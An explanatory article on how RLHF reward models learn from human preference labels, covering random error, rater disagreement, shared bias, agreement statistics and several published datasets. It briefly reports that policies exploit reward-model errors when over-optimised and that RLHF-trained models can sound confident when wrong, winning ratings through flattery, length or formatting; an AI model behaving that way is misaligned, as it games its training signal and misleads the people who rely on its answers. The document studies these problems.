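# Noise, disagreement and bias in human preference labels for reward models

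## How a reward model learns from human choices, and three ways the labels can fail

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare two answers to the same prompt and record which is better. Engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving each answer a numerical score, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI set out the standard recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) and used it to build InstructGPT.

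Reward models are trained on human choices because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can pick the better of two. The model also learns the mistakes in those choices. How much it can learn about quality depends on the kind of mistakes and on whether collecting more choices averages them out.

### From one choice to a trained model

Take a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue, which the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course on RLHF, uses as an example. Here are two invented answers:

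- The plain answer: "Air scatters blue light more than red light, so blue reaches your eyes from every part of the sky."
- The technical answer: "The sky is blue because of Rayleigh scattering, whose strength falls with the square of the wavelength, so short blue waves scatter far more than long red ones."

The technical answer gives the right mechanism but the wrong law. The strength actually falls with the fourth power of the wavelength. A rater (a person who judges AI answers) reads both answers and clicks on one, and that click is a preference label.

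For InstructGPT, a team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of roughly 33,000 prompts, so each ranking yielded between six and 36 pairs of answers. To build the reward model, Ouyang and colleagues took an ordinary language model, removed the final layer, which chooses the next word, and trained the rest to output a single number for each answer.

Turning clicks into numbers takes an assumption about how people choose. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a hidden strength, and an answer's chance of winning is its share of the two strengths added together. If the strength is e raised to the power of the answer's score, the chance depends only on the difference d between the two scores:

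P(technical answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = score of technical answer − score of plain answer

Suppose the reward model scores the technical answer at 2.5 and the plain one at 1.5. Then d is 1, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers the technical answer is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%. Scores of 101 and 100 would give the same 73%. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

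Training changes the scores so that the recorded choices become more probable. The quantity to minimise, the loss, is for each label

loss = −ln P(the answer that the rater chose)

When the score difference d is 1, a click on the technical answer gives a loss of −ln 0.73, about 0.31, and a click on the plain answer gives a loss of −ln 0.27, about 1.31. The plain answer is the less expected choice, so a click on it also changes d more. Its gradient has size 0.73 and lowers d, while the gradient from a click on the technical answer has size 0.27 and raises d. If 73 raters in 100 click on the technical answer and 27 on the plain one, the gradients cancel and d stays at 1.

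The reward margin, the difference between two answers' scores, is the vote share expressed as log-odds. A 60-40 split corresponds to a margin of 0.41 and a 90-10 split to 2.2. In practice, a reward model is trained on few votes for any one pair, so it learns from many pairs which features of answers tend to win.

The last step trains the policy, the language model that users will interact with. The policy answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues subtract a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point, because optimizing too hard for the score leads the policy to exploit the reward model's errors. Best-of-N is an alternative that requires no further training of the policy. It draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

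The penalty sets how strongly training amplifies a margin. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives the ideal result, in which training multiplies the odds between two answers by e^(margin/λ), where λ is the weight of the penalty. A margin of 1 multiplies the odds by 2.7 if λ is 1, and by 148 if λ is 0.2. Training can therefore turn a preference that 73% of raters hold into something the policy does almost every time.

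*The RLHF Book*, Lambert's textbook, describes RLHF in 2026 as one stage of a longer training sequence. It comes after training on example answers and before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result, such as the answer to a maths problem. AI models now do much of the comparing alongside people. In *Lecture 7* of the same course, Lambert estimates that a human preference costs one to ten dollars or more per prompt, while a model's costs less than a cent.

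In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert gives several reasons why people still matter. Some studies got the best results by sending hard comparisons to people and the rest to AI, and AI judges need checking against human judgment. Leading companies also treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, though Lambert says it is unknown how much of it goes into the latest models.

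### Three ways to get the same label

Label accuracy is the probability that a single label picks the better answer by some independent standard, such as factual accuracy. By that standard, the plain answer in the sky example is better because it contains no error. A label that favors the technical answer has at least three possible explanations.

One way labels can fail is that a tired rater, paid per comparison, clicks without reading at the end of a shift. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) lists fading attention and payment per example among the ordinary causes of mistakes. If the clicks are unrelated to the features of the answers, the errors are random and don't consistently favor one kind of answer.

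Suppose 80% of attentive raters would choose the plain answer, and one label in five flips at random. The plain answer then gets 68% of the labels (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Its margin shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75, but it still gets the majority, so with enough labels the reward model will at least rank the answers in the right order.

Raters genuinely disagree when they are paying attention and have good reasons to prefer different answers. For example, a physics student might notice the wrong exponent, correct it mentally, and still prefer the technical answer because it supplies a term to look up, while a parent with a six-year-old prefers the plain one. Each would make the same choice again. Collecting more labels measures the split between students and parents more precisely but doesn't remove it. A reward model that gives each answer a single score has to compromise between the two groups,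 and that compromise depends on how many students the company happened to hire.

Some apparent disagreement over values may come from raters interpreting the question differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that one rater may read "helpful" as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. Clearer instructions would help these raters, whereas a real difference in values might call for separate reward models. The paper also draws on survey research to argue that people often answer without having an opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever is salient. The resulting labels resemble random error if they are arbitrary, but if most people rely on the same irrelevant cue, the labels are an example of bias, the next kind of failure.

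Here most of the raters have forgotten, or never knew, how scattering depends on wavelength. They choose the technical answer because it includes a named effect and an exact-sounding law, which make it look like the work of someone who knows. This is systematic bias, since the raters are paying attention but are wrong in the same direction. Casper and colleagues describe the loop it can create, in which models trained with RLHF can sound confident when they are incorrect, and the confidence can earn them better ratings. Giving raters more time does not reliably fix the problem. In an experiment they cite, people checking a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with no time limit.

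Collecting more labels does not correct a bias that the labels share, and it makes the reward model fit that bias more confidently. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that if a fraction f of labels comes from conditions that shift the chance of preferring an answer by δ, the average chance shifts by f × δ, however many labels there are. With f at 0.2 and δ at 0.15, an evenly matched pair moves from 50% to 53%, a reward margin of 0.12. This margin is tiny, but the same shift recurs on every pair with the same feature, and the policy is trained on the total. The numbers are illustrative, and the paper's hypothesis that stressful working conditions bias what raters reward is untested, but the arithmetic holds for any shared bias.

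Errors can also be correlated within groups of raters without leaning one way overall, for example when raters share an employer and a set of instructions. In another of the paper's illustrations, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 between errors inside each group. Together they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Such errors still average out, but far more slowly than they would if all the raters were independent.

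The main disagreement is over which fault dominates. Lambert reports a rule of thumb, from early debates about replacing human raters with AI, that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI-generated data has the reverse. If that is right, collecting more labels would fix most of the problems with human data. Casper and colleagues are less hopeful. They class careless mistakes as tractable, but they see people's tendency to be misled by answers as a fundamental limit of the method. The two views are compatible if "low bias" only means lower than in AI labels, and Lambert also warns that biases towards flattery, length and formatting can pass from preference data into the finished model.

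### What agreement can and cannot reveal

The obvious way to check labels is to measure the agreement rate, which is the share of answer pairs on which two raters choose the same answer. If ties are excluded, two raters choosing by coin flip would agree on 50% of pairs on average.

Suppose 100 raters judge the sky pair and split 70 to 30. Two raters picked at random agree with a probability of about 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). All 100 might prefer the same answer, with 30 misclicking. The company might have hired 70 students and 30 parents with different preferences. Or 70 raters might have fallen for the wrong exponent while 30 knew better. The agreement rate is 58% in all three cases. If the mistake were more persuasive and 95 raters fell for it, label accuracy would drop from 30% to 5%. Agreement would rise to about 90%, so a manager watching only the agreement rate would conclude that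 quality had improved.

Asking the same rater again can expose random error, since the tired rater may well switch. The student and the rater who was misled by the exponent will both repeat their choices, so telling opinion from bias takes an outside standard. Ghafouri and colleagues make a related point about a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative", whose labels are perfectly consistent but measure the wrong thing.

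Since coin-flippers agree half the time, many studies report a figure corrected for chance. The most common is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Imagine two raters who each judge the same 100 pairs:

| | Rater 1 chose first answer | Rater 1 chose second answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 2 chose first answer | 38 | 13 | 51 |
| Rater 2 chose second answer | 14 | 35 | 49 |
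| Total | 52 | 48 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 38 + 35 of the 100 pairs, or 73%. Rater 1 chose the first answer 52% of the time and rater 2 chose it 51% of the time. If their choices were unrelated, they would agree on 0.52 × 0.51 + 0.48 × 0.49 of the pairs, or about 50%. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Here it is (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.46, which is "moderate" on a widely used scale.

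Kappa can be low even when raters usually agree, if nearly everything falls into one category, as could happen if raters marked answers harmful or harmless and almost all were harmless. Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013) give an example from psychiatry in *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*. Two interviewers assessed 19 patients for antisocial personality disorder. Both said no for 16 patients and yes for one, and they disagreed on two, so they agreed 89% of the time. Because "no" was so common, kappa's formula gives a chance agreement of 81%, and kappa is only 0.44.

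Gwet's AC1 uses the same overall formula but computes chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of one category. For the same patients, chance agreement is then 19% and AC1 is 0.87. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) explains that with two categories this chance term can never exceed one half. The choice between the two measures matters a good deal for lopsided labels but rarely matters much for preference labels. If the order of the two answers is random, the categories balance and both measures come to roughly twice the agreement rate minus one. Neither measure corrects for a bias that raters share, because agreeing on the same mistake still counts as agreement beyond chance.

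The reward model has a test of its own. Engineers set aside some labels during training and count how often the model gives the higher score to the answer the rater chose. This is its accuracy on held-out labels. Ouyang and colleagues went a step further and held out people. They split their raters into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward models predicted 69.6% of the new raters' choices, against 72.4% for raters whose labels had gone into training. The small gap is good evidence that the models had learned something more general than the habits of particular people. (They could not have reached 100% in any case, since raters contradict one another.)

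Accuracy on the raters' labels is weaker evidence that the models had learned what a good answer is. A reward model that scores the technical but wrong answer about the sky higher gets a point for every rater who made the same mistake, while a model that scores the correct answer higher loses those points. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". It stands in for how well the policy will turn out, which stands in for what people want.

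The label also records only that a rater chose one answer over the other, and both may be wrong. For the question about the sky, a physics textbook can settle which answer is better. Lambert also shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different AI models, and asks which is better. A rater's choice between the poems can be checked only against another reader's choice.

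## Agreement rates reported by the builders of preference datasets

An agreement rate shows how much a label depends on who gave it, but it can't be used to distinguish random error from opinion or shared bias. Most published rates fall between 60% and 80% when two people choose between two AI answers and nobody filters the labels afterwards. Higher rates usually come from easier pairs, or from labels after the builders have removed much of the disagreement.

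### How the builders chose and trained their raters

In an early summarization project, raters and researchers disagreed about what makes a good summary, and the trained model wrote summaries that the raters liked but the researchers thought were fairly poor. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues therefore trained their raters to judge summaries as the researchers did.

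The raters compared short summaries of Reddit posts. They first completed a paid training round, in which the researchers explained their own choices for some pairs. The researchers kept raters who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough, and later dismissed the lowest performers. Before reading a post and comparing two summaries of it, raters wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. The researchers paid raters by the hour, so rushing did not earn them more.

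On pairs of summaries written by a single small model, the trained raters chose the same summary as a researcher 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The standard errors are 2 and 4 points, respectively, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Across the whole training set, raters agreed with researchers an estimated 73% of the time and with one another 72% of the time.

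Training like this probably prevents some careless mistakes. It also teaches raters the researchers' standard, including any bias in it, and both effects raise the agreement rate.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues screened candidate raters by having them rank several answers to a prompt and flag sensitive text, then comparing the results with their own. They used a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. Candidates also wrote example answers to sensitive prompts. Once hired, raters scored each answer from 1 to 7 and then ranked all the answers to a prompt. The researchers wrote the instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. To save money, they had only one rater label most comparisons.

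The screened raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points). A second group, from the same vendors but not given the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time (±1.3 points). These margins are 95% intervals, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Different pairs or different instructions could easily explain the five-point gap, so it is not good evidence that screening makes people agree less. The second group produced no training data, so its figure presumably comes from the evaluation of finished models. The instructions for that evaluation put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness, whereas raters labelling the training data had to put helpfulness first.

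Both groups were also drawn from a narrow range of people. The training raters were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and three-quarters of those who answered a survey were under 35. The product's users could well agree with each other less often.

Anthropic took a much lighter approach to the dataset it used to train a "helpful and harmless" assistant, mostly letting crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowdworkers chatted with a model about anything they liked and chose between two replies at each turn. They picked the more helpful and honest reply for the helpfulness data. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model into bad behavior and picked the more harmful reply.

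About 20 prolific crowdworkers had produced around 80% of the early data. The researchers kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied, conjecturing that people who write well also judge well. They did not screen raters for agreement with their own judgments. When they later checked that agreement, it averaged about 63%, which they called poor.

The light approach may explain some of the low agreement, but the 63% comes from only about 320 pairs, which gives a 95% margin of error of roughly five points. Bai and colleagues also suspect that these pairs were a poor sample, because their reward model was several points less accurate on them than on the full test set. Agreement across the whole dataset may have been somewhat higher.

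### Hard pairs and easy pairs

In the summary project, the same researchers agreed with each other less often when the pairs were harder to judge. They agreed about 80% of the time when comparing a weaker model's summary with one by the person who wrote the post, but about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same trained policy. That 15-point difference is slightly larger than the 14-point difference between Anthropic's 63% and the summary raters' 77%.

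When the researchers discussed the comparisons with each other, agreement rose to about 95%. One may have pointed out a mistake the other had missed, or one may simply have given way. The increase suggests that few of them held preferences about summaries that argument couldn't change. The 95% figure is not comparable with the others as a measure of label quality, because the two people were no longer judging independently.

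Builders often select pairs in ways that raise agreement. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a paper on grammar correction, describes a dataset whose builders had three AI judges vote on pairs of corrected sentences and kept only the pairs with a unanimous vote. They then showed four people 50 kept pairs and 50 discarded ones. Where the people reached a consensus, the AI label matched it on 77.4% of the kept pairs and 57.9% of the discarded ones.

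*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compared highly educated in-house raters, who had several rounds of training, with people hired from the general public. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of 209 pairs. GPT-4 also judged 85 pairs, and it agreed with the in-house raters on 64% of them and with the public group on 44%.

In their main text, Yan and colleagues compare the 64% with the 70% and conclude that AI raters agree with experts less consistently than people do. But they picked the 85 pairs mainly because the two human groups disagreed on them. A rater who matches the experts on 64% of disputed pairs may well match them on far more than 70% of ordinary ones. The data support only the narrower conclusion that, where the experts and the public differed, GPT-4 sided more often with the experts.

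Pairs probably get harder to judge as models improve. Bai and colleagues found that reward-model accuracy was lower on pairs in which both replies scored highly, partly because two good replies tend to be close in quality. The agreement rates from 2020 and 2022 come from comparing replies by models that are weak by today's standards, and the same raters might agree less about the output of current models.

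### Ties and three-way choices

Some builders let raters call a tie and others force a choice. The effect of allowing ties is easiest to see in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), which relabelled 720 pairs from Anthropic's data, half from the helpful part and half from the harmless part. Two of 33 graduate students judged each pair. The students had an hour of training and deliberately vague instructions about what counted as quality, and they could choose the first answer, the second answer or "none".

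The students gave the same verdict on 59% of pairs. If "none" counts as agreeing with anything, the rate is 81%. They chose "none" 20% of the time, which is enough to work out roughly what happened in every 100 pairs:

- In 50, both students picked the same answer.
- In 9, both chose "none".
- In 22, one picked an answer and the other chose "none".
- In 19, they picked opposite answers.

Stiennon and colleagues left out every comparison in which either person was indifferent. By that rule only 69 of the 100 pairs count, and the students agreed on 50 of them, or 72%. So the same labels give agreement rates of 59%, 72% or 81%, depending on how the researcher counts ties.

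The tie option also lowers chance agreement. Two people who chose at random, but used the three options as often as these students did, would agree on about 36% of pairs, compared with 50% when there is no tie option. Agreement of 59% is therefore a better result with three options than with two.

The comparison of experts with the public also allowed a verdict of "same". Leaving that verdict aside, Yan and colleagues report that the two groups agreed on 77% of pairs and made opposite choices on 6.5%. The remaining 16.5% must be pairs in which one group picked a winner and the other chose "same". Without those, the groups agreed on about 92% of roughly 120 pairs.

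This is far above the other rates, and there are two likely reasons. Some of the prompts involved mathematics, logic or tables, where an answer can be plainly wrong. And the pairs that people call ties tend to be the close ones, so excluding ties also excludes many of the hardest comparisons. (The second reason applies to every dataset that drops ties, including Anthropic's, where Bai and colleagues kept a comparison only if the rater expressed more than the weakest available preference.)

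### Agreement after filtering

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets have the highest published figures. In the 2024 version, three to five raters judged each pair on a six-step scale that ran from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other, with no tie option. Since the scale has steps, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, used a weighted form of kappa that squares the gap between two labels:

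weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared gap between raters / average squared gap expected by chance)

Kappa here weights each disagreement by the square of the gap between labels, so a gap of four steps counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one. On the raw labels, kappa was 0.489, which is "moderate". Wang and colleagues then kept only the three labels closest to each other for each pair and discarded the 10% of pairs in which even those lay more than two points apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Also dropping the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero raised it to 0.878.

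Suppose five raters give a pair the scores −3, −2, 1, 1 and 2, where a negative score favors the first answer. Filtering keeps the three closest labels, 1, 1 and 2, which all favor the second answer. It drops the labels from the two people who preferred the first answer, one of them strongly.

With only two options, keeping the three most similar of five labels would produce perfect agreement even if annotators chose at random, because at least three labels would always match. The filtered kappa measures how similar the remaining labels are. These labels may also be more accurate, since outliers are sometimes careless clicks, but kappa doesn't measure accuracy.

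*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger and more varied successor to the 2024 dataset. It reports a weighted kappa of 0.890 for 40,476 pairs, with more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. Raters of science questions needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed experience as software engineers. Wang and colleagues credit the high kappa to strict recruitment, quality control and the removal of outliers. The filtering follows the 2024 method, so it alone could account for most of the rise above "moderate" agreement.

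The 2025 paper compares the 0.890 with 0.878 for the 2024 data. However, the 0.878 excludes zero-average pairs, while the 2025 analysis includes them. The matching 2024 figure appears to be 0.843, which would make the improvement larger than the published comparison suggests.

Kappa also depends on how widely raters spread their scores. In the 2025 data, it is lowest for the multilingual part, at 0.857, compared with 0.896 for general questions. The multilingual raters came from a different vendor, and their scores cluster near the middle of the scale, which reduces the difference between raters expected by chance. Judging from the published spreads, two raters typically differed by about the same amount in both parts, so the lower kappa probably reflects cautious scoring more than extra disagreement.

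Agreement rose similarly in other datasets after cleaning. *HelpSteer2* (2024), which collected ratings of single answers, reports a weighted kappa for helpfulness of 0.465 at first and 0.706 after at least two people had reviewed each rating. Dsouza and Kovatchev raised theirs from 0.40 to 0.64 by dropping the most disputed pairs, about 13% of the total.

### The figures side by side

The table gives the main published figures. The margins for Stiennon and colleagues are one standard error, and those for Ouyang and colleagues are 95% intervals, which are about twice as wide for the same data.

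| Source | Who was compared | What they judged | Ties | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Raters with researchers | Summaries from one model | Excluded | 77% ± 2 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with each other | Summaries from one model | Excluded | 73% ± 4 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with each other | Hardest and easiest summary pairs | Excluded | About 65% and 80%; about 95% after discussion |
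| Stiennon and colleagues | Raters with each other | Summaries in the training set | Excluded | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Screened raters with each other | Answers to varied prompts | Encouraged in rankings, dropped from reward-model training | 72.6% ± 1.5 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Unscreened raters with each other | Answers to varied prompts | Encouraged in rankings | 77.3% ± 1.3 |
| Bai and colleagues | Researchers with crowdworkers | About 320 pairs of chat replies | Weakest preferences dropped | About 63% |
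| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Students with each other | 720 pairs from Anthropic's data | "None" allowed | 59%, or 81% if "none" counts as agreeing; kappa 0.40 |
| Yan and colleagues | Experts with the public | 209 pairs from one model | "Same" allowed | 70%, or 77% leaving "same" aside |
| Yan and colleagues | AI with experts; AI with the public | 85 pairs, mostly disputed | "Same" allowed | 64%; 44% |
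| Wang and colleagues, 2024 data | Three to five raters per pair | Answers to general prompts | No tie option | Weighted kappa 0.489 raw, 0.843 to 0.878 filtered |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 data | Three to five raters per pair | General, science, code and multilingual prompts | No tie option | Weighted kappa 0.890 filtered |

The agreement rates in the last column differ mostly because the datasets use different pairs and rules. Comparisons within a single project are more informative because the task and rules vary less. "Agreement" can also mean different things. The 68% in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), for instance, is how often people agreed with their own earlier choices.

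Recalculating the agreement rates by one rule would make them easier to compare, but it requires several labels per pair, which builders often don't collect or release. Anthropic's public data, for example, has one rater per prompt. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) released the individual labels for two datasets whose builders had released only combined labels.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset of more than 233,000 comparisons from five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Raters chose among four answers, so random choices would agree 25% of the time. The researchers also prompted a model to write answers that reflected different values, so a low agreement rate on these answers could mean that the collection worked as intended.

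### The reward model as another rater

In the five-group test on InstructGPT, the reward models predicted 69.6% of unseen raters' choices, while the training raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If the pairs were of similar difficulty, a reward model was about three points worse than a fellow rater at predicting an unseen rater's choice. How close 69.6% is to the best possible score depends on how much of the disagreement between raters is error and how much is opinion.

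Anthropic compared the choices of researchers, crowdworkers and reward models trained on the crowdworkers' choices on about 320 pairs. As one would expect, the models agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the researchers. More surprisingly, the largest model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did.

Averaging across crowdworkers could explain how a reward model can agree with the researchers more often than the individual crowdworkers whose labels it learned from. Suppose the majority view among crowdworkers matches the researchers' choice on 70% of pairs, and each crowdworker departs from that view at random on 20% of pairs. Each crowdworker then matches the researchers on 62% of pairs (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2), while a reward model that had learned the majority view perfectly would match the researchers on 70%.

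The real lead was much smaller than in this invented case, and with so few pairs it may have been luck. The model also had the advantages of starting from a large language model and having some training on preferences before training on any of the crowdworkers' labels.

A separate test provides further evidence. Anthropic researchers had assembled comparisons for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, each with a designated better answer. The reward models chose that answer 86% of the time, while another research group had reported an average human score of 75%. This shows that a model trained on unreliable labels can beat a typical person by the researchers' standard, but it doesn't measure how much averaging helped, because the people in the comparison were not the crowdworkers. Averaging would not remove a preference the crowdworkers shared, such as their frequent preference for replies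 with dead links.

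## Repeated labelling: how much disagreement is error and how much is opinion

Asking raters to judge the same pair again helps separate random error from genuine disagreement, but few researchers have done this for preference labels. Their results suggest that a large part of the disagreement comes from individual raters changing their own answers, though some of these changes probably reflect weak preferences and how the question is asked rather than carelessness.

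### The same person asked twice

The most direct test, reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, is small. Participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one that could draw on stored facts about them and one that could not. Ten participants returned after three days and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). They repeated their choice 73.9% of the time (34 of 46) when they had first called an answer "much better", and 58.6% of the time (17 of 29) when they had called it "slightly better".

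Self-agreement matters because it limits how well people can agree with each other. Suppose a rater picks the first answer of a pair with probability p each time. The rater's two choices match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 68% if p is 80%. Two different people who both have a p of 80% also match 68% of the time. If people differ in p, they match less often. For raters picked at random from a large group,

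agreement between people = average self-agreement − 2 × (variance of p across people)

If half the raters have a p of 80% and the other half a p of 20%, everyone still agrees with themselves 68% of the time. The variance is 0.09, so two random raters agree only 50% of the time (68 − 18). The gap between self-agreement and 100% therefore measures instability, and the gap between self-agreement and agreement with others measures stable differences of opinion. (People who remember their first choice may repeat it for that reason, which would make them look more stable than they are.)

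A self-agreement of 68% is what we would expect if people had firm preferences but recorded the wrong choice one time in five. But 75 comparisons are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% interval runs from about 57% to 77%, which corresponds to error rates from 31% down to 13%, and the real uncertainty is larger because each person contributed several comparisons. The difference between strong and slight preferences could also be due to chance. And since participants could answer "about the same", some of the 24 mismatches may be changes to a tie rather than reversals.

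The test can't measure how much people's opinions differ, because each participant judged answers to their own questions and no two people judged the same pairs. The 68% figure also doesn't apply to other tasks. Raters in the early summarization project agreed with each other 72% of the time, so by the formula above they must have agreed with themselves at least 72% of the time.

### Whether there is a preference to measure

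Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some of this instability comes from people who have no preference. They start from a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who found that people's answers to the same political questions, asked months apart, were sometimes close to random. They rank three kinds of label by how much each reveals about the rater's values. Non-attitudes, which people produce because the task demands an answer, reveal the least. Constructed preferences reveal more, but people form them on the spot, so a different wording or mood gives a different result. Genuine preferences reveal the most, and they stay the same when the question is reworded or asked again later. A fourth category, measurement artifacts, covers misreadings and confusion about the scale.

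The paper recommends excluding or downweighting non-attitudes, asking better questions where people construct preferences, fixing the task where it causes confusion, and training on the remaining labels.

To find out how common each category is, the researchers used two datasets in which people gave scores out of 100. In one, PRISM, people from many countries scored AI replies in conversations. The researchers looked for near-identical prompts scored by the same person and counted a difference of 15 points or more as an inconsistency. They found 136 inconsistencies among 683 candidate pairs, or 20%.

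This count is too high as a measure of instability. Only 65 of the 136 cases involve the same reply, and a rater who gives different scores to different replies has done nothing inconsistent. The researchers kept the 44 cases in which the prompt, the reply and the model were all identical, and sorted them by hand:

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
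| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's message, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

The sorting depends heavily on the subject of the conversation. The researchers classed a case as a non-attitude when they couldn't think of a preference someone might hold about it, so they put all 18 greetings and similar exchanges in that category. Only four of the 44 cases concerned contested values, which are the researchers' main worry. Context may explain some of the other cases, because PRISM's scores come from whole conversations, and "You're welcome" might deserve 100 after good advice and 50 after bad advice.

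The second dataset, PluriHarms, is a better test of how wording affects scores. One hundred people scored how harmful prompts were, including three pairs that the researchers considered the same request in different words. People scored the two prompts in a pair within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time.

In one of these pairs, both prompts asked how to reverse-engineer an app, one mentioning a security researcher and the other a student of penetration testing. About 22% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart, but these differences cancelled out, and the averages were 48 and 49. In another pair, both prompts asked how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. About 24% of raters had large differences between their two scores, and the averages were 80 and 65. Adding more raters would have averaged out the individual differences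 in the first pair, but it would not have removed the 15-point gap in the second.

The reactor prompts are arguably not quite equivalent, since only one of them mentions ignoring alarms. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and there were only three pairs.

### Do inconsistent raters lean one way?

Ghafouri and colleagues say they do. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each rater

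inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within a theme / variance expected for the same number of that rater's prompts picked at random

A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. The half of raters with lower ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and average harm score was −0.65. According to the paper, inconsistent raters are systematically more permissive, and filtering them out shifts average scores by 13 points and flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

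The 13 points are the difference between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half. If both halves scored equally many prompts, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half that amount. The changed verdicts come from a simulation that repeatedly drew panels of five raters and took a majority vote. An appendix reports 17 changed verdicts when the panels came only from the more consistent half and 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% may combine these two counts.

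A more serious problem is that the ratio never compares two scores for the same prompt. Suppose one rater gives 90 to all five prompts about privacy, and another gives 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the prompts become more serious. The first rater has a ratio of 0, which counts as perfectly consistent, and is also harsher on average. The second counts as less consistent because they distinguished between the prompts. So the link between consistency and harshness could arise because strict raters give high scores to every prompt on a dangerous theme. The 13-point gap is weak evidence that unstable raters are lenient, and Ghafouri and colleagues say it remains an open question whether filtering by this measure would improve a reward model.

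### What inconsistency implies about preferences

Even a clean repeat test can't show that someone has no preference. The 68% self-agreement in the three-day test would arise if people leaned towards one answer on every pair and chose it 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). It would also arise if they had firm preferences on 36% of pairs and chose at random on the other 64% (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68).

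Asking a third time doesn't help distinguish the two explanations, because both predict three identical choices on 52% of pairs. With four choices, the predictions are 41% and 44%. Telling the explanations apart easily takes around ten repeats, where the predictions are 11% and 36%, but by then most people would remember their earlier choices.

The difference matters less for training than for psychology. Coin-flip labels average out to a reward margin of zero, so they waste money but don't teach the model anything false. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a choice someone makes in 75% of contexts can be a weak preference worth training on. A shared cue, which may have swayed people on the reactor prompts, does more damage.

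### Why several people split over one pair

The other way to repeat a label is to give the same pair to several people. *Diverging Preferences* examines two datasets built this way: MultiPref, with four raters per pair, and HelpSteer2, with three to five. The researchers called a pair contested if raters preferred different answers and at least one had more than a slight preference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were contested.

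Those shares alone say little about opinion. Four raters who all prefer the same answer, but who each slip 12% of the time, would fail to be unanimous on 40% of pairs. The researchers therefore read samples of contested pairs and recorded what seemed to divide the raters. A pair could have several causes, and these are the main ones:

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
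| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for instance in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
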